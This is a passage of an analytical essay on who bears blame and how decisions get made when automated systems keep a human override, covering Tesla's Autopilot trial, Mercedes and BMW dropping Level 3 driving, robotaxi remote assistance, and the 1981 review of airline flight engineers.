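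Mercedes's promise added less than it seemed to, because German manufacturers were already liable for injuries caused by defective products. But having made it, Mercedes would have found it awkward to argue that a driver should have been watching the road. The company also had reason to be confident, since Drive Pilot at first worked only at up to 60 km/h on suitable motorways. Mercedes has since dropped the system from the updated S-Class.

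### Should the power to override carry blame?

People who can override a machine have good reason to accept some responsibility for it. They may see a danger that the machine misses, and they are sometimes the last people able to prevent a crash. If McGee had borne no blame, other drivers would have had less reason to leave a dropped phone on the floor. Tesla made a similar point in a statement before the trial, noting that McGee was speeding and overriding the system at the time (quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*, 2025).

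An override shouldn't shift any blame to the operator if nobody could have used it in time. No one could have saved Herzberg in the 0.2 seconds after Uber's alarm. If Vasquez had been allowed to look away until then, as a Level 3 driver is, it would have been unreasonable to hold her responsible for what followed.

A fair rule would therefore base responsibility on when the person first had both a reason to act and enough time to do so, much more than on when the machine gave up control. Under that rule, Vasquez and McGee share the blame because their job was to watch throughout, but a Level 3 driver who gets two seconds' warning does not.

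It is hard to decide how much attention to expect from people supervising reliable automation, since they tend to stop checking it. Courts can reasonably expect drivers to be more attentive than average, but a manufacturer that can predict the lapse should share responsibility for it. Judge Bloom reasoned similarly before the trial, writing that McGee's admission didn't automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to prevent the collision (Stempel, 2025).

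The same reasoning applies to someone who approves an AI agent's harmful command, although driving law doesn't cover that case. Anthropic's hired testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. An employer who blamed one employee for doing the same would be punishing a mistake most people make.

### What each rule encourages

How a court divides the blame affects what manufacturers build. Suppose a manufacturer's cars issue 100,000 takeover requests a year to drivers who are holding phones. In the rough model of takeover times, one driver in 45 misses a ten-second deadline and one in 3,900 misses a twenty-second deadline. If one missed deadline in 100 leads to a crash that costs $200,000, the longer warning prevents about $4.4 million of harm a year.

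If the sensors for a longer warning cost $3 million a year, they are worth buying. But a manufacturer that pays for only 33 percent of the harm would save less than $1.5 million, so it has no financial reason to buy them. It would need to pay for about 68 percent of the harm before it had one.

Punitive damages can make up the difference, though imprecisely. In Benavides, they raised what Tesla owed to almost twice the harm the jury had assessed. The Chamber of Commerce calls such liability an "innovation tax" and warns that manufacturers will abandon safety features to avoid it. That risk is real if a company can't predict what it will owe. A company could also respond by making its automation harder to misuse, for example by keeping Autopilot off after a driver's third strikeout in a week.

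Giving users immunity may also tempt a cautious company to issue a takeover request whenever its software is unsure, if the request eventually moves responsibility to the user. Drivers would then get frequent unnecessary requests and might start to ignore them. The UK's transition period reduces this temptation because the company remains responsible while the user prepares to take over. A regulator could reduce it further by publishing how often each vehicle model requests a takeover and how many requests were necessary.

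Users respond to these rules only if they know which one applies. In Britain, someone in a Level 3 car will be able to watch a film without risking prosecution for how the car drives, but doing the same in a Level 2 car on the same road would be a serious legal risk. McGee said he knew that driving safely was his job, but his 23 strikeouts suggest that knowing this wasn't enough to keep him watching the road.

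## Does keeping both modes lead to a decision or put it off?

Courts divide the blame after a crash. Long before that, whoever runs an optionally crewed system has usually had a chance to decide whether it still needs both modes, and may have let it pass. There is an argument that this is the normal result:

1. A switch lets people use a machine before anyone has shown that it is reliable.
2. Use builds dependence, as customers, staff and budgets adjust to a machine that does the work.
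3. Meanwhile, the people who could do the work instead lose practice, move on or never get hired.
4. Going back becomes harder every year, so the organisation ends up committed to the machine without anyone having decided to trust it.

The best reply to this postponement argument starts from what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. Too little is known about a new technology's effects to show what should be changed, so, in Collingridge's words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the effects are clear, change is slow and expensive, partly because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it (*Social Control of Technological Risks*).

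Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct later, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem. Keeping a human mode is a good example. The purpose of the switch is to let people use a machine before anyone has proved it reliable, because much of the proof has to come from use. People would also come to depend on a machine without a human mode, and its owner would have no way back. The loss of skill is real, but an organisation can pay to prevent it. It can also avoid drift by setting a deadline that forces a decision while going back is still easy.

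But this reply works only while it remains easy to return to crewed operation. A machine can be easy to crew on delivery but almost impossible to crew ten years later, even if the cockpit and its switch haven't changed. Whether that happens depends on what organisations do, and some have run both modes long enough to show the result.

### Level 3 cars go back to constant supervision

BMW followed Mercedes's Drive Pilot with a Level 3 system of its own, Personal Pilot L3, in March 2024. In early 2026 both companies dropped Level 3 from the updated versions of their flagship saloons and turned to Level 2 systems instead. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* gives the details for BMW:

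| | Personal Pilot L3 | Level 2 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €6,000 | €1,450 in the iX3, with a similar price expected in the 7 Series |
| Top speed on motorways | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| What the driver may do | Read emails | Let go of the wheel, but not look away |

BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes had similar trouble. According to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, US customers paid Mercedes $2,500 a year for a system that worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, on certain highways in California and Nevada. Mercedes had also ended its contract with the supplier of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers.

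S&P Global, a market research company, also cites liability as a reason, since a Level 2 system leaves it with the driver. Stellantis, which shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025, also said the system was complex to validate, which comes closest to a reason about safety evidence. Neither German company is reported to have said how often drivers answered takeover requests in time, which is information the hedge was meant to provide.

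The driver is responsible again, but the car still does most of the driving. The Level 2 car steers itself at more than twice the speed and in more kinds of traffic, so it may well end up doing more of the driving than before. The driver now has to watch it, and the month-long studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers suggest that people get worse at this as they get used to the car.

The withdrawals show that a company can reverse course. But they are an easy test of the postponement argument, because hardly anyone depended on Level 3. Few people had bought it, and those who had still drove themselves everywhere except in traffic jams. Neither company has ruled out trying again. A Mercedes spokesperson expected a more useful system within two or three years, and BMW's head of research said in March 2026 that the company would pursue Level 3 if it found a viable business model.

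### Robotaxis without a safety driver

A robotaxi company starts with a safety driver in every car and has to decide when to remove the driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020. In a paper that month, it described 6.1 million miles of automated driving there, nearly all with a safety driver aboard. For cases where the safety driver had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone. The simulations added 29 collisions and minor contacts to the 18 that really happened.

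In trials of this kind, a safety driver's interventions hide the machine's mistakes, and simulation is a good way to deal with that basic problem. But Waymo ran the simulations itself, and a record of 47 contacts can serve as a test only if someone set a limit beforehand.

Tesla moved later and then quickly. By August 2026 its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running without safety monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla announced that its fleet had driven more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

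A million miles is too few to show much about fatal crashes. Americans suffer a little over one road death for every 100 million miles they drive, so a fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a 90 percent chance of driving a million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in less than two days. Minor crashes are common enough to be more informative. Tesla also has data from monitored rides and customers' cars, so it didn't necessarily rely on the announced mileage.

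On the day of that announcement, Tesla sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin. These cars have no steering wheel or brake pedal, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). If the software doesn't work well enough, Tesla can keep the cars off difficult roads or park them, but it can't put a driver in them. The US Navy gave up the same option when it ordered ships without crew quarters.

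People still help driverless cars remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number of remote agents on duty at about 70 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a question when a situation is unclear, and its software can reject their advice. About half the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a US-based response team can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla's remote staff can do more, and may drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

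That last detail comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven companies' answers to his questions about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in.

The staffing figures set only a loose limit on how often the cars could get remote help. Waymo's 70 agents work a combined 11,760 hours a week, while the cars drive about four million miles and give 400,000 rides. If each question took a minute, the agents could answer one every six miles, or nearly two per ride. So an outsider can't tell whether remote help is very rare or happens on most trips.

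The companies also told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But according to an NTSB investigation that the senator's office cites, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. A car and its remote agent can therefore fail together even when the car correctly asks for help and has time to wait for the answer, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

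### From three people in the cockpit to two, and perhaps one

Early jet airliners carried a flight engineer, a third crew member who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. From 1948, US rules required one on any transport aircraft above 80,000 pounds. In 1965, regulators replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload and soon certified the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots.

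The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, still wanted a third person on the 737. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* says an extra set of eyes, ears and hands would help if a pilot became incapacitated or the workload rose. In 1970 an arbitration panel ordered United Air Lines to fly its 737s with a crew of three for the length of the next union contract. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) found that United was still doing so in 1981, when nearly every other US airline flew the 737 with two. The report's chronology mentions no test that would have ended the arrangement.

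Boeing didn't know how many crew members its next airliner would need. By the end of 1978, it was planning three different flight decks for the 767, according to Boeing's *767-300 Flight Deck*. The 1981 task force then concluded that safety didn't require a third crew member, and flight engineers gradually disappeared as airlines retired their older jets.

Manufacturers have since proposed going further, with one pilot flying alone in cruise while the other sleeps. The EU Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, commissioned a study of the idea. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody could yet demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The sleeping pilot would in effect be a fallback user, and a slow one:

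- People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The project's own simulator experiment found no effect on how crews performed, but it had few participants, and the 35 minutes comes from earlier research.
- An earlier simulation suggested that pilots take about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. The sensors that Rutten and colleagues examined are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated.
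- A pilot flying alone in one simulator session chose the wrong airport for a diversion. Nobody corrected this until the second pilot came back.
- The pilot at the controls couldn't go to the toilet for 120 to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average.

The manufacturers hadn't shared details of the systems meant to solve these problems, so the study shows that the idea hasn't been proved safe, which is a weaker finding than that it is dangerous. The study's opinions aren't necessarily EASA's, according to its disclaimer. But the agency took the same position and wants new cockpit technology and more research before going ahead, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). It had already moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*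 (2025). IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, doubts that anyone could ever reduce the risks to a tolerable level.

Pilots have their jobs at stake as well as their lives. Still, waiting seems to cost little here, because Rutten and colleagues expected no real economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on how long pilots may work, and they found no sign of such a change.

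### How the cases came out

| Case | Outcome so far | What mainly decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight engineers on new airliners | Settled for the machine | A public review of workload and accident records |
| Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis | Settled for the machine, with remote help | The companies' own judgement |
| Mercedes's and BMW's Level 3 cars | Settled for the person, at least on paper | Cost, weak demand and liability |
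| Second pilot in cruise | Kept on purpose | No demonstration of equal safety |
| Third crew member on United's 737s | Drifted | A union contract |

Four of the five cases ended in a decision of some kind, which is more than the postponement argument implies. But people argued about these cases in public, and programs that drift without a decision seldom make the news, so their real share is probably higher.

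The clearest example of drift also went the "wrong" way, because United kept the person instead of the machine. When nobody decides, the mode already in use continues. EASA's three-year delay leaves two pilots in the cockpit, so it does little harm to safety. The same delay in a fleet that already drives itself would leave the machine in charge for three more years. With AI coding agents, changing the default settings is enough to make indecision favour automated review instead of human review.

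### What separates a hedge from a delay?

An organisation that wants its switch to lead to a decision needs five things, and each closes off a different way of avoiding one.

1. Somebody writes down in advance what result would end each mode. Otherwise almost any record can justify carrying on. There should be a result that removes the person and another that withdraws the machine.
2. The organisation collects data that could fail those criteria. The data have to include the rescues people made and, through planted faults or simulation, those they missed.
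3. A named person or body has to decide. BMW and Mercedes had managers who could drop an unprofitable option, but it isn't clear that anyone had the job of judging whether the handovers worked.
4. The decision has a date, and it comes while going back is still affordable.
5. A budget keeps the human mode usable until then, by paying for practice, staff and equipment.

The ferry example shows how to choose the review date. If the crew takes over in only 30 percent of the cases where it should, a ferry with unreliable automation is worth 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 50 = −17. Permanently restoring crew control is worth 60, a gain of 77. Suppose the cost of rebuilding a crew starts at zero and grows by 10 each year. It will exceed the gain after a little under eight years, so a review in year ten would be too late to justify restoring the crew. Spending on practice slows the growth in that cost, which leaves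 more time to gather better evidence.

Criteria written early may be poor because the people writing them know so little, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The organisation should therefore be free to revise them, as long as it does so openly and before it sees the results they will apply to. Even a rough criterion, such as no more than one necessary rescue in 10,000 hours, gives critics a standard to hold the organisation to.

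### The list applied to the flight engineer

The 1981 review of airline crews is a good case for checking the whole list because McLucas and colleagues published their reasoning and most of their figures.

The case began as a labour dispute. The government agreed to set up the task force in a deal with the pilots' union that averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Three days later President Reagan appointed its three members: a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days to advise the President and the Secretary of Transportation, and reported on day 119. Named people therefore had to give advice by a set date, although the regulator still made the final decision on each aircraft.

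The criteria were weaker. Reagan asked whether two-person crews were safe and whether approving them was consistent with the government's legal duty to promote safety. Existing rules listed kinds of workload to consider but didn't specify what accident rate would justify keeping the third crew member. The task force worked out how to compare the accident records only after it had started work.

The task force had unusually good data. US airlines had been flying some jets with two people and others with three since the mid-1960s, and the two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, so there was already a long record of flying without the third person. The task force also compiled its own list of 230 accidents from 1971 to 1980 and identified 74 in which investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor.

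| Crew-related accidents | Crew of two | Crew of three |
|---|---|---|
| Per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Most accidents happen near airports, so the task force gave more weight to the rate per departure. It found neither difference statistically significant and concluded that crews of two were at least as safe.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The published rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half to 1.4 times the rate for three-person crews. The comparison would probably have revealed a doubling of the risk, but it could easily have missed a 25% increase. The aircraft also differed in size and routes, which might have hidden an effect of crew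 size in either direction.

Some evidence pointed the other way. When three-person crews voluntarily reported near collisions they had noticed in time to avoid, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases. That is roughly the one-third share expected if all three looked out equally well, and it doesn't show that the other two would have missed the aircraft. Two-person crews also reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. McLucas and colleagues decided that unverified reports couldn't settle the matter, but recommended considering the lessons from them in cockpit design and procedures.

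The three-person option stayed open even though nobody set money aside for it. Airlines still had many jets designed for three, so they had to keep employing and training flight engineers, and Boeing was planning to equip its first 767s for a crew of three. If the answer had been that the third person was needed, the industry could have acted on it. Ten years later, with fewer flight engineers and most new cockpits built for two, that would have been much harder.

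The review therefore had a date, named people and data that could have revealed a large problem. Its criteria were vague, and the decision could be reversed only because of luck. Even so, the review compares well with United's experience. United flew 737s with a third crew member for more than ten years without settling whether the third person made flights safer. The task force reached an answer in four months, largely from accident records the government already had.
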